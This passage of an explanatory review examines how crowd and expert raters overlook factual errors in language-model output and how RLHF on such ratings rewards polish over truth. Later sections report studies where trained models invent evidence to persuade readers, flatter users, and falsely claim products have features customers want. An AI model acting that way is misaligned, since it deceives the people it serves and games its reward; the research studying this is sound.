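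About 48 of every 100 marks on GPT-3's text would then be real errors, compared with about nine of every 100 on the human text. Workers had marked the two about equally, so their marks alone would have hidden this fivefold difference. The estimate is rough, because one person judged the marks by careful reading and ten marks per type is a small sample. But it suggests that workers looking for errors will mark some even in good text.

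### Pooling ten workers

If each of the ten workers independently finds an error with probability r, all of them miss it with probability (1 − r)^10, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − r)^10

The table applies this formula to the average recall that Dou and colleagues report for one worker.

| Type | One worker's precision | One worker's recall | Chance that at least one of ten finds it |
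|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 | 99% |
| Off-prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 | 98% |
| Needs Google | 0.78 | 0.20 | 89% |
| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Bad math | 0.72 | 0.14 | 78% |
| Technical jargon | 0.61 | 0.12 | 72% |
| Self-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 61% |
| Grammar and usage | 0.30 | 0.04 | 34% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.22 | 0.03 | 26% |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 18% |

Ten workers are enough to find nearly all the repetition, but at these rates they would miss about three-quarters of the encyclopedic errors and a larger share of the commonsense ones.

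The formula assumes that every error of a given type is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each worker finds half of the errors with probability 0.30 and cannot find the other half, perhaps because no worker knows the subject. Average recall is still 0.15, but ten workers will find only 49% of the errors, not 80%. For the same average recall, differences in difficulty always lower the share of errors that ten workers will find.

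Another weakness is that the recall figures compare each worker's marks with those of the other nine, because nobody had a list of the real errors. If one of the nine marked something by mistake, a worker who rightly left it alone lost recall. An error that all ten missed did not count. True recall could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

### High precision only for some errors

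Dou and colleagues describe their workers as having high precision and low recall. Recall was low for every type of error, but precision varied. It was 0.88 for redundant and off-prompt text, 0.22 for encyclopedic errors and 0.17 for commonsense errors. For 83% of the words that one worker marked as a commonsense error, none of the other nine workers used that label.

Some of that 83% of marks may still have been correct. Perhaps only one worker in ten knew that the Lincoln Navigator already existed, or the others noticed the same problem and labeled it incoherent. The researchers did not try merging similar error types, which would have shown how much of the disagreement was about labels. Thomson and Reiter note that for every type of error except off-prompt, fewer than half of the cases had marks from two or more of the ten workers. Still, only an estimated 48% of the marks on GPT-3's best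 text were real, so it is hard to assume that a lone mark is correct.

Pooling makes false marks a bigger problem. Suppose a text has ten errors, and each worker finds three of them and also marks one correct passage as an error. Each worker's precision is 75%. Ten workers together will find nearly all ten errors, but if each marks a different correct passage, they will add ten false marks, and the precision of the pooled marks will fall to 49%.

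Researchers could remove most scattered false marks by counting only errors that at least two workers found, but this would also remove real errors that few workers notice. With a recall of 0.35, at least two of ten workers will find an error 91% of the time. With a recall of 0.03, as for encyclopedic errors, that falls to 3%. The rule would therefore keep most repetition errors and discard nearly all encyclopedic errors.

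Rare errors also make it hard to compare models. In repeated random samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, workers made an average of 14 encyclopedic marks per sample, with a standard deviation of 4. Another model would need roughly 25 such marks before the difference was clear. Each sample has about 500 annotations, which would cost about $1,750.

The researchers trained a program on the marks, and it had the same difficulty with facts. It found 96% of the "Needs Google" passages and 82% of the redundant ones, but none of the encyclopedic errors and only 6% of the commonsense ones.

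### Why the basketball workers found more

Both studies recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, but the basketball workers found most of the simple false statements and agreed about them far more often. They knew the sport and had statistics to check the reports against. They also took 20 to 25 minutes per report, about two to three times as long per word as Dou and colleagues' workers typically spent. Their task was easier too, because many of the errors were wrong numbers or names, and the reports contained an error roughly every 14 words.

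So crowd workers can find content errors reliably under good conditions. But these results are weak evidence about the average crowd worker, because only four of the 18 applicants passed the basketball test and ten did not attempt it. Dou and colleagues' workers had also passed long paid training.

These trained workers marked more errors in GPT-3's standard text than in human text, while Clark and colleagues' workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. Looking for specific errors may have helped, but the training, pay and texts also differed. Neither error-marking study had similar workers rate the same texts on an ordinary scale, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from marking errors. A direct test would plant known errors in a set of texts, then have one group of workers rate the texts and another group mark the errors.

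SCARECROW did not let workers look things up, which limits what its data can show about false statements. Workers made an average of 483 "Needs Google" marks per sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, about 35 times the number of encyclopedic marks. Nobody checked how many of the "Needs Google" statements were false.

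## 2023–2024: the same weakness in ratings of chatbot answers

Marking every error is slow and expensive, and researchers and developers usually evaluate chatbots by asking for a single overall judgment instead, either a score for an answer or a choice between two answers. They do this because one chatbot may have to summarize an article, plan a holiday and explain a tax rule, and few criteria fit all three tasks. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type any request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

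The final number doesn't reveal how the rater weighed a wrong date against a clumsy sentence or a missing step.

### What lowers an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to find out what determines the overall score people give an answer. For each of a set of requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, they collected answers from four 2023 language models and one written by a person, 900 outputs in all. One group of Prolific workers imagined they had sent the request themselves and scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

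A second group checked the same outputs for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, offers to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevant material, factual errors, unfaithfulness to the request, and self-contradiction. Because the groups were separate, nobody in the first group had this list in mind when scoring.

The researchers then used a regression, which looks for the weights that best predict the first group's scores from the second group's marks:

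score ≈ s − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here s is the typical score of an output with no errors, e₁ is 1 if the output has the first type of error and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the number of points that error takes off, all else being equal. Refusals lowered scores the most. Factual errors and unfaithfulness lowered them much less.

Four of the ten types got a weight of zero, and these were also the rarest. Bad grammar was among them, and it was rare because the models almost always wrote correct English. So the experiment is not evidence that raters would forgive bad grammar, or that they care more about grammar than about truth.

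Rarity does not explain the low weight of factual errors, though. The regression was a Lasso, which shrinks weights towards zero, and with yes-or-no marks it shrinks the weights of rare errors most. Workers marked factual errors in about 6% of the outputs and refusals in only about 2%.

Some of the difference makes sense, because a refusal gives the user nothing, while a recipe with one wrong quantity may still be useful. The marks were also the same for trivial and dangerous mistakes.

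### Off-topic answers that seemed less true

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly everyone was reading well enough to notice that the answer was about something else.

But workers also marked the off-topic answers more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate guide to pruning roses should count as correct even if the request was about sloe gin. The researchers suspect that workers formed a first impression of the whole answer and then found more faults in answers they disliked. Fabbri and colleagues had suggested much the same about their crowd's scores for summaries. Some workers may have taken "factually incorrect" to include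 answers that were wrong for the question. Either way, their marks for factual errors partly measured something other than accuracy, even though these workers had passed the check.

The workers also had little time. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and their median rate of over £13 an hour implies that they typically took less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, go through the list of errors, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

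For a second experiment, the researchers checked a sample of new outputs themselves. They found factual errors in 20.3% of the ordinary answers (based on only about 60 outputs), while workers had marked factual errors in 4.3%. The gap was wider for answers from models instructed to sound assertive. Workers marked factual errors in 2.2% of those answers, and the researchers found them in 24.6%.

### Ten cups of coffee a day

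Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put errors into answers, whereas a regression can only use the errors that happen to occur. They chose 40 questions that need no special knowledge and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each. Some were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a person learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

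Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major errors were wrong facts or bad advice. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared the answers in pairs and could call a tie. Each worker needed more than 5,000 completed tasks and a 99% success rate, and could not submit a choice for the first 20 seconds. Each pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts judged 200 of them. These "experts" had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subject of each question.

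Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two answers have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win this share of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. For each fault, the table shows how many points lower the answer scored than the correct 100-word answer (calculated from the published ratings).

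| Change to the correct answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 |
| Grammar mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 |

Cutting a correct answer in half lowered its rating among crowd workers nearly twice as much as filling it with major errors did. By these ratings, the workers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the experts.

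The crowd's ratings of answers with major factual errors and of ungrammatical answers differ by ten points, which is close to a tie. Wu and Aji write in their summary that answers with factual errors did better than ungrammatical ones, which makes the difference sound more striking than it is.

The crowd and the experts differed mainly in how they treated false statements. The crowd penalized short answers almost as much as the experts did, but penalized major errors only about a quarter as much. Random clicking by many workers could explain why crowd ratings lie close together overall, but not this difference, because it would shrink every gap by about the same proportion. The comparison rests on rather few expert judgments, since some versions appeared in only 28 expert comparisons, against 880 for the crowd. By a rough calculation, the standard error is about 60 points for an expert rating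 and 12 for a crowd rating.

GPT-4 was much harsher on errors of every kind, but it too took off more for bad grammar than for major factual errors.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, the remedy that had worked for short restaurant descriptions in *RankME*. It did little for the crowd. On accuracy alone, workers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. They gave long correct answers 1056, although neither the long nor the short ones contained any errors. Length was thus affecting their judgments of accuracy more than accuracy was. (The experts also rated the longer correct answers as more accurate, at 1180 against 1040.)

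Many workers were probably not reading closely or thinking about what they read. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, since they did not need to look up whether ten cups of coffee a day is good for stress.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built such models, mostly from LLaMA, Meta's open model of that year. They trained them mainly on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

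About 70 Mechanical Turk workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers also ran Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions such as "What is the name of the bird in *The Lion King*?"

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
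|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Posted conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Answers to short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The training that made the models popular with raters had lowered their scores on this test. Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement in general knowledge or programming either.

The imitation models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same request again, it repeated the list format 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's.

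One request was to explain how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older way of training a program by trial and error. Both answers opened with a general paragraph, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The imitation model's was entirely wrong, starting with the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action (it has no critic). A reader who doesn't know the field has almost nothing except the format to judge them by.

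This is weaker evidence about the raters than it first appears. Nobody counted the errors in the answers that workers compared, and the knowledge tests used different questions. Many of the 255 requests may have needed little knowledge, and the researchers had removed programming requests because crowd workers could not review them reliably. On requests for ideas or a friendly letter, the imitations may have been nearly as good as ChatGPT.

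The fall in the Natural Questions scores may also exaggerate how much the models lost. Training on long conversational answers could make a model worse at giving the few exact words the test looks for, and the researchers suspect a conflict of this sort. It is more certain that the models did not improve. Raters judged the models nearly equal where the tests showed a large difference, and GPT-4 made much the same mistake as a judge.

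### What specialists wrote about long answers

If the raters lacked knowledge, specialists should give different reasons for their choices. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with a degree and work experience in one of seven fields, such as biology, law or history. These specialists compared pairs of paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit, either two human answers or one human answer and one from a 2022 version of GPT-3. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each choice and explained it in writing.

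The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that cites web pages. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Twelve specialists and six crowd workers chose an answer because it was more complete. Crowd workers more often chose an answer for being concise or specific, qualities that anyone can judge.

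In one case, a biologist rejected an answer because it said blood thinners break up clots, which they cannot do. The crowd workers had source documents but could only check whether those documents supported a statement.

The two sets of explanations concerned different questions and models. The specialists also wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention everything, including accuracy. The lower figure of 20 still means that crowd workers often thought about accuracy.

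Specialists did not always agree on which answer was best. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues think this was because the specialists valued different things, and that asking for one overall verdict is part of the problem.

### The case for trusting preferences

Both specialists and crowd workers in that study most often chose an answer because it was easier to understand. Even an accurate explanation fails if its reader can't follow it. Clarity, good organization and a suitable tone help make an answer useful, so a rater who rewards them is judging quality.

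The argument also holds that a chatbot exists to serve its users, who may reasonably prefer a full, readable answer with a small mistake to a terse one with none. Someone planning a birthday party loses little if the chatbot gets the origin of the piñata wrong. On this view, a researcher who says that raters give factual errors too little weight is only replacing the users' priorities with the researcher's own. The low weight reflects what people want, and preference is the proper target.

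Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, accept part of this. They write that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." But they also wanted to see the two separately, so they added style to the formula behind the Arena ranking. If a and b are the strengths of two models, the chance that the first wins a vote becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

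where z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists.

Length affected ratings the most. After the adjustments for style, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features.

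As Li and colleagues point out, the adjustment may remove some real quality, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as showing its reasoning. Subtracting the effect of length and formatting also won't penalize a model for a false statement that voters didn't notice.

### Whether raters would change their minds

The case for trusting preferences assumes that raters saw the errors and decided they mattered little. The average deduction for an error is the probability that a rater notices it multiplied by the points the rater then takes off. If that average is 0.3 points, raters may have noticed every such error and taken off 0.3 each time, or noticed one in five and taken off 1.5. Overall scores look the same in both cases, but only the first supports trusting preferences.

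The evidence suggests that d is low. Even the workers whom Hosking and colleagues told to look for errors found them in about a fifth as many answers as the researchers did. Wu and Aji's crowd hardly separated true answers from false ones even when asked only about accuracy, which gave them no reason to weigh readability.

Programmers overlook errors too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time, partly because those seemed more correct. But 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained false information. Follow-up interviews indicated that polite, thorough, textbook-like writing had made participants less watchful.

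Estimating c requires raters who know about the errors. The second group in the study by Hosking and colleagues comes close, because those workers gave an overall score after checking for errors. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the first group's did. The researchers take this as a sign that looking for errors changes how people score. It may, but the same people now supplied both the error marks and the scores, and anyone who thinks an answer contains a mistake will tend to score it lower. Average scores barely changed. The human-written answers, which had the most marks for factual errors, dropped from third place to last of five, but their average fell only from 3.62 to 3.50.

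*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. People rated a shopping chatbot after using it, then rated it again after learning whether the product they had chosen met their needs. Satisfaction with a chatbot trained to please users in the moment fell sharply. In simulations, such a chatbot would claim that a television had the 8K resolution a customer wanted when it did not. These errors harmed the user by design, so the study provides little evidence about harmless ones.

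Studies of trust mostly show the same pattern. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), after seeing scores for how likely an answer's parts were to be true, people who had trusted the answer trusted it less and people who had distrusted it trusted it more. When two extreme groups both move towards the middle, some of the movement is usually chance. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), 299 American users said they would trust and use a chatbot less if it mishandled conflicting information, though people do not always act as they predict.

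*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people about errors they had encountered. Trust had fallen significantly for 31% and slightly for 20%, while 49% reported no change. The 49% is the best support here for the view that many users tolerate mistakes. But only 3% expressed unrestricted trust, so some of the 49% had probably already expected errors. Several said their trust depended on what was at stake, and one said they would never rely on ChatGPT for an important question in an unfamiliar field.

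None of these studies had raters choose between two answers and then choose again after learning that their choice contained a false statement, so nobody knows how many votes would change. The number surely depends on the request, and would be larger for medical advice than for party ideas.

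## 2020–2026: what happens when models are trained on these ratings

When developers train a chatbot on ratings, errors that raters overlook can affect what the chatbot writes. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which three OpenAI projects between 2019 and 2022 helped establish for language models.

### From choices to rewards

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed raters a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They collected about 65,000 of these choices. The language model would write about a million summaries during training, far too many for people to judge, so the researchers first trained a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model gives each text a number r, its reward. The difference between two rewards determines the predicted chance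 that a rater prefers text A to text B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two texts have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and if one text's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

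In the last step, the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training score = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the summary under the original and the adjusted model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange texts that get undeservedly high scores from the reward model.

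Nothing in this process checks facts. Accuracy earns a reward only if raters noticed errors when they made their choices.

### A polished wrong answer

Suppose one answer is polished but contains an error, and another is plain but correct. Assume that a rater who notices the error still picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, while a rater who misses it picks the wrong answer 70% of the time because it reads better. If q is the chance that a rater notices, the wrong answer wins this share of comparisons:

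0.1q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.6q

At q = 0.2, the wrong answer wins 58% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the wrong answer ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, higher than the correct one. The two answers win equally often at q = 1/3, and above that the correct answer wins more often.

| Chance of noticing (q) | Wrong answer wins | Its lead in reward | Chance that most of 3 raters pick it | Chance that most of 101 raters pick it |
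|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | +0.85 | 78% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 58% | +0.32 | 62% | 95% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 35% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 22% | −1.27 | 12% | under 1% |

Adding raters of the same kind or collecting more comparisons helps only if q is above 1/3. Below that, it makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With 100 comparisons, the 58% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the correct answer might come out ahead by luck. With 10,000, the margin is about one point and the wrong answer almost certainly wins.

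A lead of 0.32 looks small, but training can magnify it. The language model with the best possible training score would multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by e^(0.32/β). That is 1.4 if β is 1, and about 600 at the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used. (Real training stops short of this optimum.)

A simpler method is to have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this method in a mathematical analysis of models that agree with users' false beliefs. In the example above, if the model writes the wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one otherwise, the wrong answer is kept whenever it appears at least once, however small its lead in reward. This happens 59% of the time with four attempts and 97% with 16.

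The example makes an important simplification by treating each pair separately. A reward model fits one set of patterns to thousands of pairs. It might learn from easy cases, where most raters notice errors, to penalize errors in harder cases too. It might also learn that raters usually prefer the more polished text.

### How the first projects checked their raters

OpenAI's first attempt at summaries produced a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on 60,000 choices by workers from the labelling company Scale AI, and they call the result a "smart copier". The workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the source, which are much like the copied openings that Gillick and Liu's crowd rated highly. The instructions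 told workers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was a safe strategy. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some workers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. They warn against evaluating a model with the same workers who supplied its training data, since this mostly shows that the model has learned to please them.

Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their raters much more closely. They paid raters by the hour, so rushing earned them nothing extra. Paid training showed raters which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and they could ask questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers kept measuring agreement and dismissed the weakest raters.

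OpenAI next trained GPT-3 to follow instructions of all kinds and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The test was meant to find people sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. These contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A second group of raters, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, served as a check.

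| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers and workers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers and raters | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: raters with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
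| Ouyang and colleagues: training raters with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: second group with each other | 2 | 77% | 0.55 |

(The last column is a rough calculation that assumes guessers choose every option equally often.)

The closer supervision seems to have worked, since raters now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. On a subset of the comparisons, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If the researchers were right, these raters were above the tipping point. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one choice per pair to cover more pairs. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so a good part of the ordinary disagreement probably came from details they had missed.

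None of these figures includes errors that everyone missed. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to consider six things, listed generally in order of weight. Accuracy came third, after how well the summary captured the essence of the post and how clear it was. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They say truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that prioritizing them in training would have required difficult design decisions.

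### Early models became more accurate

The training did make summaries and answers more accurate, at least in the raters' judgment. Stiennon and colleagues' raters scored the trained model higher for accuracy than a model that had only imitated human summaries, although its biggest gain was in how much of the post it covered. On tasks where all the information should come from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may have come from an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated answers written by the contractors.

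The reward model for summaries had learned something about content. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. A model that scored only the quality of the English would probably not have preferred the original so consistently.

The reward model also had a bias towards longer summaries. Raters made small edits to improve some summaries. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also trained more and more strongly against an early reward model. The summaries first improved, then got worse, while the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising.

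Newer models have a recognisable style that may come partly from raters' preferences. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how models continued human-written openings before and after their final stages of training. One detector of AI writing flagged 9.2% of the continuations from before those stages and 98.5% of those from after, with length held roughly equal. The final stages include much besides training on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the style came from raters.

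### Wrong answers that people accept more often

In OpenAI's projects, raters could read the whole post or prompt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, where people had little time to check the model's work. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

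For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 with two reward models. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they based that reward on a pilot study instead. People in the pilot typically tried two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its task.

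People then judged the output for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after this training. For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers on Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so reading one in full in that time would have required well over 1,000 words a minute. For the programming questions, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

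| Task and source of the reward | Wrong output accepted: before | Wrong output accepted: after | All judgments that were wrong: before | All judgments that were wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was hardly any more correct. The readers in the first row judged the trained model's output less accurately than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the results.

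The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same task passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easy to find.

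### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that much of this effect came from how the experiment was set up. During training, the software cut each passage to about a tenth of its average length. They estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of being right, and the reward model could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

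Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer Llama model that reasoned step by step and showing the whole passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely improved, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human readers or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions.

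Wen's team replied that they had restricted the information intentionally, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable model of a hurried rater, but the article doesn't mention the restriction and describes the training as standard practice. The reply also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the language model, which would ordinarily have the text it was answering questions about.

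The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers when the arguments are better, but it is now in doubt how often ordinary training produces such arguments. Both versions of the experiment fit the worked example, with the reward model as the rater. A judge without the passage can hardly detect an error, so q is close to zero and training rewards persuasion. The same training method improves accuracy when the judge has the passage, because it can then detect many errors.

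### Training on users' satisfaction

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has misled people in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The same article cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which paid raters, too, were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

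The effect can be very large when raters cannot check what the model tells them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reused the simulated shop from *RLHS*, where customers could see a product's price but had to ask about its features. They compared a Llama 3 model before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it: before | Claimed the product had it: after |
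|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In terms of the worked example, q was zero at the time of rating. The researchers also used the model's probabilities for answers to a multiple-choice question to estimate how likely it considered each feature to be present. These estimates deteriorated much less than the model's claims did, so the training seems to have weakened the link between the model's estimates and its statements to customers.

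### Separate rewards for separate errors

One remedy is to train on marked errors, like those in SCARECROW, instead of on overall choices. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tried both kinds of feedback with the same crowd workers, who read a small language model's answers alongside the source passages. For the detailed feedback, they marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support, and noted missing information. For the overall feedback, they compared pairs of answers, taking into account every error they could find. Each task took about six minutes per question.

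Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of the three kinds of fault and combined them:

total reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness

The reward model for facts gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. A false sentence therefore scores lower than a true one, however well it reads, as long as the model catches the error. The model classified about 78% of sentences correctly.

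The reward model for overall preferences picked the answer that workers preferred only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reward model for completeness was right 71% of the time.

Workers then judged 200 answers from each version of the language model. The version trained with separate rewards made fewer factual errors than the version trained on overall preferences. It gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of comparisons, and the other version did in 9.5%. On overall quality, workers preferred the version with separate rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and the other in 24.5%, but that difference (61 to 49) could easily be chance.

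Training on overall preferences also greatly reduced factual errors, while irrelevant and repetitive text increased. One would expect the opposite if raters judged only surface form. These workers had the passages and instructions to look for errors, so they probably noticed many.

Developers who use separate rewards must also decide how much weight to give each fault. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the answers became shorter and less factual. When they removed the reward for facts, the model guessed at answers and made little use of the passages.

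Raters can also explain in words what is wrong. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers had a model revise its summaries according to written comments, then trained it on the best revisions. With only about 100 comments, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's. Because this again measures human preference, it provides little evidence about factual errors.

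### Helping raters notice errors

One way to raise q is to use specialists as raters. In Xu and colleagues' study, specialists cited accuracy more often than crowd workers did. In the worked example, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the wrong answer's share of wins from 58% to 40%. This would reverse the direction of training, even though the specialists would still miss half of the errors. But a general chatbot would need specialists in many subjects.

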